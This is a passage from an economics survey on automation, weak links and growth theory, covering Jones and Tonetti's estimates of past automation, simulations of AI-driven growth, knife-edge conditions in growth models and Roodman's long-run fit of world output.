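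Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proposed a different explanation in 2019. They assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (ε is below 1). Economists call such tasks weak links, because all of them are needed and the least productive ones limit output. As in Baumol's argument about industries, whatever machines make cheaply earns a falling share of income, so capital's share of income can stay far below the share of tasks that machines do.

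In this model, steady automation produces steady growth. Suppose machines are already plentiful, ε is 1/2, and firms then automate half of the remaining human tasks. Each task that still needs people gets twice as many workers, and half as many tasks limit output. Together, these changes have the same effect as quadrupling the number of workers. If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the number of those tasks halves about every 69 years, and output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. Automation thus acts as if it multiplied the number of workers, which is the form of technical progress that Uzawa's theorem requires for balanced growth.

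Growth would speed up only if firms automated a rising percentage of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.6 percent of remaining tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 percent from 2000 to 2023. This roughly steady rate fits the theory well, but Aghion and his co-authors took the pace of automation as given, so they did not explain why it should be steady.

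They also assumed that machines never get better at a task after taking it over. In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu dropped that assumption. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving existing machines lowers it, because their output becomes cheaper. If these effects offset each other, growth can be balanced even when automation is far from complete.

Computers provide some evidence for this. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The spread of computers to new tasks may have outweighed their falling cost at first, and the reverse may have happened later. Manufacturing fits less well. Benjamin Jones and Liu themselves estimate that the average productivity of machines at their tasks there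 has grown little since 1960, which would leave little to offset wider automation. But they assumed that productivity had no other sources of growth.

### What would free software be worth?

The idea of weak links comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development, named after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The disaster would have happened even if every other part of the shuttle had been perfect.

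The same reasoning gives a formula for how much an economy gains when one kind of task becomes unlimited. Divide all tasks into software and everything else, and let ε be 1/2. Output is then given by

1/Y = a/S + b/R

where S is the output of software tasks, R is the output of all other tasks, and a and b measure how much the economy needs of each. Under competition, software's share of income, x, equals the share of the right-hand side that a/S makes up. If software becomes unlimited, a/S falls to zero and 1/Y shrinks to 1 − x of its old value. Output is therefore multiplied by

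1 / (1 − x)

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer (a factor of 1/0.98). Likewise, if a project takes 100 hours and two of them are spent on programming, it would still take 98 hours if programming took no time.

For other values of ε, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − x))^(ε/(1−ε))

The table shows how many times output multiplies.

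| Share of income earned by the tasks that become unlimited | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The gain from automating software is small whatever the value of ε, but the gain from automating large parts of the economy depends heavily on it. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. With ε at 0.3, GDP would rise by just under 20 percent. In their slides from January 2026, when they still set ε at 1/2, the same calculation gave 50 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Jones later considered AI replacing half of all inputs. He reports a gain of 19 percent, which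 is the result for ε at 0.2. Timothy Taylor quotes this figure in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

All these gains are one-time increases in the level of GDP per capita, so a 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth for that decade only.

The formula probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it holds all other tasks at their old level, which means the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would double with ε at 1/2 and rise by almost half with ε at 0.3. The formula also leaves out the effect on research, so it can't show whether AI would speed up the discovery of new ideas.

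### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti used a model with weak links to estimate how much of America's past growth came from automation. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and each can improve at its own pace. They used Bureau of Labor Statistics data on private business from 1950 to 2023, Department of Agriculture data on farming from 1950 to 2021, and official industry accounts for computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017.

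Official statistics don't record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago, such as fitting windscreens in car plants. It then estimated, for years about a decade apart, how far each task had been automated. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates, weighting every task equally. They call the result a "heroic measurement".

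They also had to assume that the tasks machines take over at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They justified this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work that is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at inverting matrices, so matrix inversion takes a lot of human labour and is an obvious job for a computer.

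In private business, output rose as if every worker had become 2.3 percent more productive each year. Firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. With ε at 0.3, this alone accounts for at least 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. All other sources of productivity growth, including people getting better at their tasks, therefore contributed at most −0.1 percent a year combined.

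This low figure is more plausible because the official data had already removed the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

Machines must therefore account for nearly all of the growth. TFP growth can be written as

TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share × machines' lead

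where the lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The lead was more than 3 points in every sector they studied.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 percent of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if machines had kept improving at this pace but firms had automated no more tasks.

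| | TFP growth (percent a year) | Share of remaining tasks automated (percent a year) | Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | Growth lost by freezing automation (percent of TFP growth, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, frozen in 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 |
| Agriculture, frozen in 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers, frozen in 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 |
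| Motor vehicles, frozen in 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Retail trade, frozen in 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software, frozen in 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 |

The loss is so large because the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become steadily cheaper. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. The losses in most individual industries are smaller mainly because the calculation assumes automation stops at a later date, so the lost growth has less time to build up.

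A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Counting only the savings at the time of the switch would therefore miss automation's contribution to growth.

These results depend heavily on the dates from ChatGPT. If automation was really half as fast as they imply, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster. The 87 percent also falls to 57 percent with ε at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with ε at 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the questions many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

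### Two simulations of the future

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automation makes it cheaper too. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They call this feedback a flywheel. The weak links and the rising difficulty of finding ideas slow it down. They set β, the parameter for that difficulty, at 3, based on work by Bloom and colleagues.

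In the model's slow version, AI continues the trend of earlier automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

In the slow version, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth much later depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth rises without limit until income in the equations becomes infinite. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards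 zero without reaching it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19 percent. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Growth explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even here, the weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

The exact dates are very uncertain. The fast version begins in 2020, but American GDP per capita has grown by only about 2 percent a year since 2022. Starting the simulation in 2026 instead would move the explosion to the mid-2060s. Jones and Tonetti estimate that sources of productivity other than better machines and better workers, such as how well the economy allocates resources, have been lowering growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. They assume that this drag fades away, which has little to do with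 AI but may explain part of the mild acceleration in the slow version.

The results changed considerably within a year. In January, with ε at 1/2, the machines' lead in private business was 6.2 points, and projected income in 2060 was 19 percent above its old trend. In newer results that Jones presented in a talk in May, growth in the fast version reached 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10.

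In the model, automation speeds up on its own, but the historical data show no clear sign of this. The measured pace of automation in private business has slowed slightly since 2000, though it has increased substantially in software.

### Would AI take over tasks faster?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Some critics accept the model but reject its input values. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in the fast simulation.

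The post argues that past machines each did a narrow job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn in one task to many others. This change began about a decade ago, so it could hardly show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The post also cites measurements by the research group METR showing a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and expects physical work to follow the same pattern. It argues that robots mainly need more data and computing power, along with ordinary hardware engineering, and predicts that they will do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030.

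Jones and Tonetti list work that they think people will probably keep doing for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The Bayesian Investor post predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The value of ε would then matter much less for growth, because something other than human labour, such as energy, would limit growth.

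The two sides expect very different rates of automation. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Reducing that to 1 percent between 2026 and 2030 would mean automating about half of the remaining tasks every year. The fastest sector in the historical data averaged 4.2 percent a year. The critics expect much faster automation than anything in the record, but the record contains no technology that could learn most kinds of work. The past pace is therefore a weak guide if AI is that general, and a fairly good one if each kind of work still needs its own machines and training.

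A job may also take longer to automate than its most visible task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. Jones argues that automating three quarters of the tasks in a job can raise wages, since the worker becomes the scarce part of a more productive process. If AI takes over every task, wages fall, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

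Not all economists who study bottlenecks expect slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Whether this happens depends on how strongly research feeds back into further research.

Estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely even for the next ten years. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7 points.

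### Jones's two scenarios

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones treats both rapid acceleration and "business as usual" as possible. In the first scenario, AI soon automates most programming, and better software leads to AI agents that can do the work of remote employees. Billions of these agents, working much faster than people, then invent better chips, robots and medicines, and the robots take over physical work.

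In the second, AI is the latest in a long line of inventions, including electric power, engines, semiconductors and the internet, many of which automated part of research as well as production. If such inventions kept growth from slowing, as Jones had already suggested in 2023, AI would do the same for a while longer.

Jones's view lies between the two. He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known race in 2005. AI also can't create more land, and Taylor adds that organisations and laws take time to change.

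Despite the delay, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Harm could also come sooner than the benefits, because damage to one weak link can bring down a whole system. Jones cautions that his perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

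## Does exponential growth depend on a mathematical coincidence?

Theories of steady growth all contain something that grows at a constant percentage rate, such as technology in Solow's model or the research workforce in Jones's. A quantity grows this way only if the amount it gains each year is exactly proportional to the amount already there, which is called a linear relation. The linearity critique of growth theory is that economic relations are rarely exactly linear, and that a small departure changes the long-run outcome completely.

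Suppose a fixed number of researchers add to knowledge, A, according to

dA/dt = c × A^φ

where dA/dt is the amount added per year, c is a constant and φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. (In the notation of the semi-endogenous model, φ is 1 − β.) If φ is 1, twice as much knowledge means twice as large a yearly gain. The table starts with A at 1 and growth at 2 percent a year.

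| Years | Level, φ = 0.9 | Growth, φ = 0.9 (percent) | Level, φ = 1 | Growth, φ = 1 (percent) | Level, φ = 1.1 | Growth, φ = 1.1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 29 | 1.4 | 55 | 2.0 | 165 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 357 | 1.1 | 2,981 | 2.0 | 9.8 million | 10 |
| 500 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 2.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Knowledge grows at a constant rate only if φ is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. With φ at 0.9, knowledge keeps increasing but its growth rate falls towards zero. With φ at 1.1, growth accelerates until knowledge becomes infinite after 500 years. Robert Solow wrote of AK models in 1994 that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck" (quoted in Dalgaard and Kreiner, *Endogenous Growth*, 2003).

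We cannot tell from the American record whether φ is exactly 1. If income followed this equation with φ at 0.9 and averaged 2 percent growth over 150 years, its growth rate would fall from about 2.3 to 1.7 percent. Average growth in the two halves of the period would differ by 0.3 percentage points, but the difference would have to be about 1.2 points to stand out from the yearly swings. Growiec (2010) points out in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* that no data could rule out a small enough departure from 1.

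### Where each theory puts the linear equation

Jones argues in *Growth and Ideas* that every model of sustained exponential growth needs such an equation. The models differ mainly in which quantity the equation describes.

| Theory | What grows in proportion to itself | What doubling it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Solow | Technology | Double its yearly gain, for reasons outside the model |
| AK | Capital | Double the output available for investment |
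| Lucas | Human capital | Double the skill that an hour of study adds |
| Romer, and Aghion and Howitt | Ideas | Double what the same researchers add to knowledge |
| Jones | Population | Double the number of children |

Solow's model assumes that technology grows exponentially, so it is open to the same criticism as the theories he mocked. Jones uses this criticism to choose between theories. For each theory, he holds people's behaviour fixed, doubles the quantity assumed to grow exponentially, and asks whether its yearly gain would plausibly double too.

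Capital alone fails this test, because a capital share of one third makes φ about one third. In the AK model, side benefits from investment must be exactly the right size to make up the difference. For human capital, a natural starting assumption is that ten hours of study a week add the same amount of skill for a beginner as for an expert, which would make φ zero. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow showed that the wage data fit an equation in which φ is below 1, although each year of schooling raises wages by a roughly constant percentage, which might look like evidence for a φ of 1.

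For ideas, φ would be zero if each researcher made a constant number of equally useful discoveries, positive if old ideas helped people find new ones, and negative if people made the easy discoveries first. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is slightly above 3 for the American economy, which implies that φ is about −2, far from the value that Romer's model requires.

Linearity is easiest to justify for population. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, argues that it is a fact of nature, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. If population grows exponentially, the equation for ideas doesn't have to be linear, because any positive β gives steady growth. For example, φ can be 0.9 or −2.

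Solow was not persuaded. In comments from 2003 that Growiec quotes, he replied that birth rates probably depend on the size of the population, that fertility is "surely a social phenomenon in rich societies", and that populations often follow S-shaped curves. The disagreement is partly about two different requirements. Twice as many people will have about twice as many children if each person behaves as before. But exponential growth also requires births minus deaths per person to stay constant, and people choose how many children to have. The American birth rate has fallen by more than three quarters since 1800. Jones notes that proportional reproduction does not guarantee a growing population, and he has built a model in which population growth eventually stops. His defence therefore explains why the population equation is linear, but not why the population growth rate should be constant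 or even positive.

### What Growiec proved

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, proved in 2007 that any model of exponential growth contains at least one knife-edge condition. His 2010 paper extends the theorem to every sufficiently smooth growth pattern specified in advance, including S-shaped curves and growth by equal yearly amounts. The proof is that if a model's equations hold exactly along the chosen path, adding any nonzero constant to one of them, however small, makes that equation fail.

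Growiec also showed that tiny changes can produce completely different outcomes. Suppose income, X, starts at 1 and grows according to

dX/dt = 0.02 × X + k × X²

If k is zero, income grows exponentially at 2 percent a year forever. If k is 0.0001, growth starts at 2.01 percent and income becomes infinite after 265 years. If k is −0.0001, growth starts at 1.99 percent and income never exceeds 200 times its starting level. Yet after 150 years, income in both nonzero cases is still within 11 percent of the exponential path.

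The theorem is about models, and Growiec sets out three lessons that economists could draw from it but doesn't choose between them. The first is one Jonathan Temple argued for in 2003, that exponential growth is a convenient assumption and economists should not put too much weight on what models imply for the infinitely distant future. The second is that it is useless to criticize a model of exponential growth for having a knife-edge condition, because every such model has one. The third is harsher, that economists should stop designing models to reproduce a known pattern and build them up from data on individual people and firms.

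Temple's view seems the most useful for the American trend. An explanation only has to produce roughly constant growth over 150 years, which doesn't require an exact coincidence. It does require some quantity to grow at a roughly constant rate, and if φ for ideas is near −2, a fixed number of researchers cannot produce that growth.

### Growth that slows but never ends

If population growth stops and research intensity levels off, the number of researchers becomes constant. Economists have sometimes assumed that growth would then come to a halt, but in Jones's equation it only slows down. If λ is 1, so that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the equation implies

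yearly percentage change in the growth rate of ideas = growth rate of researchers − β × growth rate of ideas

If the number of researchers stays constant, β is 3 and ideas are growing by 1 percent a year, the growth rate falls by 3 percent in a year, from 1 percent to about 0.97 percent. The decline slows as growth slows, and growth never reaches zero.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, call any path of this kind "regular growth". They describe it with a damping coefficient, which is the percentage decline in the growth rate divided by the growth rate itself. For ideas with a constant number of researchers, this coefficient equals β. If growth starts at rate g and the damping coefficient is d, the level after t years is

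starting level × (1 + d × g × t)^(1/d)

The table shows what happens when growth starts at 2 percent a year.

| Damping coefficient | Level after 100 years (start = 1) | Growth after 100 years (percent) | Level after 200 years | Growth after 200 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 7.4 | 2.0 | 54.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 (equal yearly amounts) | 3.0 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
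| 3 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.15 |

Philippon's additive growth in TFP is the case where the coefficient is 1. For income per person in Jones's model, the coefficient is 1/γ, or 3 if γ is one third. Growth would then never end, but income would take more than 16,000 years to rise tenfold, which most people would probably call stagnation. If the number of researchers instead shrank at a steady rate, growth would end. *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023) shows that knowledge would approach a fixed ceiling.

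Endless growth with a constant population also depends on how much people care about the future. When Groth and colleagues let a planner choose how many people do research, growth continued only if the planner gave future welfare the same weight as present welfare. If the planner discounted the future at any constant rate, however small, the planner eventually moved everyone out of research and consumption stopped rising.

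The same formula fits the growth of rich countries after the Second World War very well. Groth and colleagues estimate damping coefficients from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. These estimates imply that over the fifty years from 1951, growth slowed from 2.3 to 1.9 percent in Britain and from 12.4 to 1.3 percent in Germany. But Groth and colleagues don't claim that regular growth explains the data better than an economy settling into exponential growth. Germany was rebuilding and catching up, so its growth would have slowed under either theory.

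### Do new products absorb the extra researchers?

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt proposed a different way to explain steady growth in the late 1990s. In their models, a larger economy develops more products, and each product needs its own research. Growth in the productivity of each product depends on the number of researchers who work on it:

productivity growth = θ × R / N

where R is the total number of researchers, N is the number of products and θ is a constant. If the population doubles, both R and N eventually double. Each product still has as many researchers as before, so growth doesn't change. This removes the false prediction that growth should rise with the number of researchers, and growth can continue even with a constant population. Policy also regains its power over long-run growth, because a subsidy that permanently raises the share of workers in research puts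 more researchers on each product.

In these models, growth stays constant only if two conditions hold exactly. Progress on each product must be linear in what people already know about it, and the number of products must grow as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of products grew slightly more slowly, research per product would keep rising and growth would accelerate. The American research workforce has grown much faster than the population, so the number of products would have had to outpace the population by the same margin.

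The models also make a prediction about single products, which Bloom and colleagues tested. Jones, a co-author, explains that they looked at individual technologies because national figures could not refute the theory. Research might be as productive as ever within each product while researchers were spread across more and more products. According to the formula, the 18-fold rise in research on chip density should have raised the growth rate of density 18-fold, but that rate stayed the same.

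Some studies support the product-line explanation. Growiec cites Joonkyung Ha and Howitt (2007) and Jakob Madsen (2008) as evidence that the linear equation may belong in the production of ideas after all. But nobody can count product lines directly, so researchers using national data have to estimate their number indirectly. Evidence from single technologies is more direct, but it covers only a few technologies.

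*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post by Philip Trammell, describes a further problem with most of these models. In them, growth would speed up without limit if society stopped adding products while research effort kept growing, so endlessly creating new products looks like an enormous waste. Young's model avoids this because extra researchers on the same product soon achieve very little.

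### Can a model do without the exact condition?

Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the condition for endless growth is less strict than it looks, because the equation for ideas needs to be linear only when the stock of knowledge is very large. In their example, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε) between existing knowledge and researchers. If ε is above 1, growth settles at a positive rate even with a constant population. If ε is below 1, ideas eventually grow only as fast as the population. Each outcome holds for a range of values, but Dalgaard and Kreiner see little hope of ever measuring ε.

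Their example still requires that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the number of new ideas. If the number rose by slightly less, growth with a constant population would fade. An ε above 1 also means that knowledge could keep producing new knowledge without researchers, which is hard to picture.

*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) extends the product-line approach. In its model, growth settles at a constant rate from any starting point and for a wide range of parameter values, even if production as a whole responds more than proportionally to the factor that drives growth. This doesn't contradict Growiec's theorem, because Peretto varies the parameters within a given set of equations, while Growiec also allows the equations themselves to change.

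Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, reduce the model to one equation, in which the change in the growth rate of GDP per capita depends on the growth rate and its square. They estimated it on data from many countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns to firms' knowledge, which in a simpler model would make growth explode. This estimate depends on the model being right. Jones's theory implies an equation of the same form, so data that fit it don't specifically support the explanation based on product lines.

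### When does growth return to its old rate?

An economy can have a balanced growth path without ever settling on it. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which a semi-endogenous economy settles on its path in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*. Their model has fixed rates of saving and research, and part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each year.

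If more knowledge does not reduce the number of new ideas overall, and returns to capital and knowledge diminish fast enough, the economy approaches its balanced growth path from any starting point. If more knowledge makes new ideas moderately harder to find, the proof shows only that the economy returns to that path after small disturbances. The estimate of φ for the United States, about −2, falls in this second case.

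When φ is very negative and knowledge becomes obsolete quickly, the economy can cycle instead. If knowledge rises above its path, new ideas become so scarce that they no longer replace what becomes obsolete, and knowledge falls below the path. Discoveries then become easy again, and knowledge rises back above the path. In one example, where half of all knowledge becomes obsolete in each period, these cycles appear once φ is below −2.96. This threshold is close to the American estimate only because the example assumes such rapid obsolescence. At 2 percent a year, the rate in the paper's main simulation, the same formula puts the threshold at about −100. Such cycles are therefore very unlikely to explain actual swings in growth.

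Le Van and colleagues also simulated permanent changes to the economy. The table shows the effects on growth in percentage points. The short-run effect is the largest effect in the first ten years.

| Permanent change | Knowledge, short run | Total output, short run | Knowledge, long run | Total output, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research becomes twice as efficient | +2.69 | +0.27 | 0 | 0 |
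| Saving rises from 30 to 40 percent of output | +0.34 | +1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| φ rises from −0.2 to 0 | +1.05 | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| Population growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year | – | – | +0.64 | +0.95 |

An extra percentage point of population growth raises growth in total output by less than a point, so output per person grows slightly more slowly. This result comes from a cautious assumption about how much knowledge and labour together add to output. With a larger role for labour, which Le Van and colleagues also consider, the extra point instead raises growth in output per person by about 0.1 points.

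In Jones's model, growth returns to its long-run rate because ideas get harder to find. This rising difficulty slows growth after a boost, such as the jump in the number of researchers in the earlier example. When ideas grow unusually slowly, the research workforce rises faster than difficulty, and growth picks up. In Romer's model, where β is zero, nothing returns growth to its earlier rate after a change in research effort. Rising difficulty therefore makes growth stable, although it also means that sustaining growth takes ever more research effort.

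But the growth rate this force pulls towards depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With β at 3, growth in ideas would move towards 2 percent a year if the number of researchers grew by 6 percent a year, and towards 0.5 percent if it grew by 1.5 percent. In the product-line models, growth returns to a rate set by the number of researchers per product. These theories can explain why growth recovers from a disturbance, but the long-run growth rate stays the same only while the inputs that set it keep growing as before.

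## When do changes in inputs change the growth rate?

Growth has been steady for only a small part of economic history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled estimates of world output that reach back a million years. In these data, world output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400 and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Much of the extra output fed a larger population, but growth in income per person sped up too.

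### When more output meant more people

The leading explanation is a feedback between people and ideas, which Ronald Lee modelled in 1988 and Michael Kremer in 1993. For most of history, when a society produced more food, its population grew and incomes stayed near subsistence. More people had more ideas, everyone could use those ideas, and output rose again. Each round began with a larger population, so ideas came faster. Kremer considered the extreme case where income per person never changes, which makes population exactly proportional to output.

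Kremer also compared five regions that developed in isolation from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The odds of such a match by chance are only 1 in 120, but five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have led partly because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

The feedback works only if people have more surviving children when output rises. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says this link ended in about 1880, when fertility in developed countries began to fall even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. In Charles Jones's 2001 model, fertility falls once people become rich enough. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technical progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on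 each. In both models, growth speeds up for a very long time and then settles at a roughly constant rate.

The American record fits this account only loosely. By Roodman's figures, US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person grew faster after 1870 than before. Ideas from abroad, longer schooling and rising research intensity can explain the difference. The transition is therefore a better explanation of why world growth stopped accelerating than of why American growth settled at 2 percent.

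### Fitting one curve to twelve thousand years

Roodman tested whether a single equation could describe the whole acceleration. Informally, it is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ covers influences such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The random shocks feed into later growth, so a plague or a bad climate can delay everything that follows. This lets the model give a probability for each observation, which earlier curve-fitting exercises mostly could not do.

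Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by almost half. The model fit the data closely, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. But output that grows this way becomes infinite at a finite date, and the model's median estimate of that date was 2047.

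Leaving out δ and the shocks, the growth rate in any year is 1 / (B × years left until that date). That gives 0.3 percent in 1500, 1.2 percent in 1900, 6.5 percent in 2019 and almost 9 percent in 2026. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, so the curve was already wrong by 2019. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. That curve, which reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, has already failed.

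Roodman did not expect infinite output either. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could take off or collapse. He pointed out that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, because ideas give increasing returns once people, capital and technology all depend on output.

The fit is weaker evidence about the distant past than its precision suggests, because nobody measured output in 5000 BCE and the estimates are highly uncertain. Roodman's chart also has logarithmic scales on both axes, which make the agricultural and industrial revolutions look less abrupt. The same data are consistent with slow exponential growth until about 1500, one long transition that ended around 1900, and faster growth since. The speed of growth around the Industrial Revolution is unlikely under Roodman's own model,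 which is evidence for a distinct break. The estimated effect of existing technology on further discovery is slightly positive in the full data but negative when the data start in the year 1000.

If growth sped up in sudden steps in the past, it could do so again. In 2000, Robin Hanson described the history of world output as a sequence of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and extrapolated to a next phase in which output doubles within days. His extrapolation is little more than a guess because it rests on only two or three past steps.

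### The condition for accelerating growth

The semi-endogenous model shows what the feedback requires. Ideas grow at a rate of R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort, and output is A^σ × L, where L is the number of workers. (Few enough people do research that we can ignore them here.) Until now, R depended on the number of people. Suppose instead that society spends a constant share of output on research and that money can buy research effort without limit, for example as AI systems. R is then proportional to output. If the number of workers making goods is fixed,

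growth rate of A = constant × A^(λσ) / A^β = constant × A^(λσ − β)

More knowledge raises output, which funds more research, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the first effect is stronger, which requires λσ > β, or equivalently γ = λσ/β > 1.

With γ at one third, growth still fades. If a sudden expansion of AI research raised growth from 1 to 10 percent a year, and β is 3 while λ and σ are 1, growth would halve within five years and be back at 1 percent after 45. Income would have tripled by then, so this would be an enormous level effect. If the population grows at a rate n, buying research with output raises long-run growth in income per person from γ × n to

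γ × n / (1 − γ)

or from a third of n to a half.

Jones gets the same result in a model where machines take over a growing share of research tasks. In this model, growth explodes once that share reaches β. He illustrates this with a β of two thirds, but he estimates that β is 3 for the American economy, in which case even automating all research would not make growth explode.

The value of γ is not settled, however. Jones cites two studies that put it much closer to the threshold. One used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and found values from 0.7 to 1.3. The other used the settlement of German refugees after the Second World War and found 0.89. Both compared regions, so they may count what one region gained by drawing people and firms from another as a gain for the whole economy.

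The condition is much weaker if machines can also replace the workers who make goods. Output is then A^σ × K, where K includes the machines that do the work people used to do. With i as the saving rate and δ now as the rate at which machines wear out,

growth rate of K = i × A^σ − δ

This is the AK model, except that A keeps rising. In the ordinary AK model the growth rate is constant, but here every new idea raises it permanently. A growing economy also funds a growing research effort, so new ideas keep coming however hard they are to find. The growth rate therefore keeps rising for any γ above zero.

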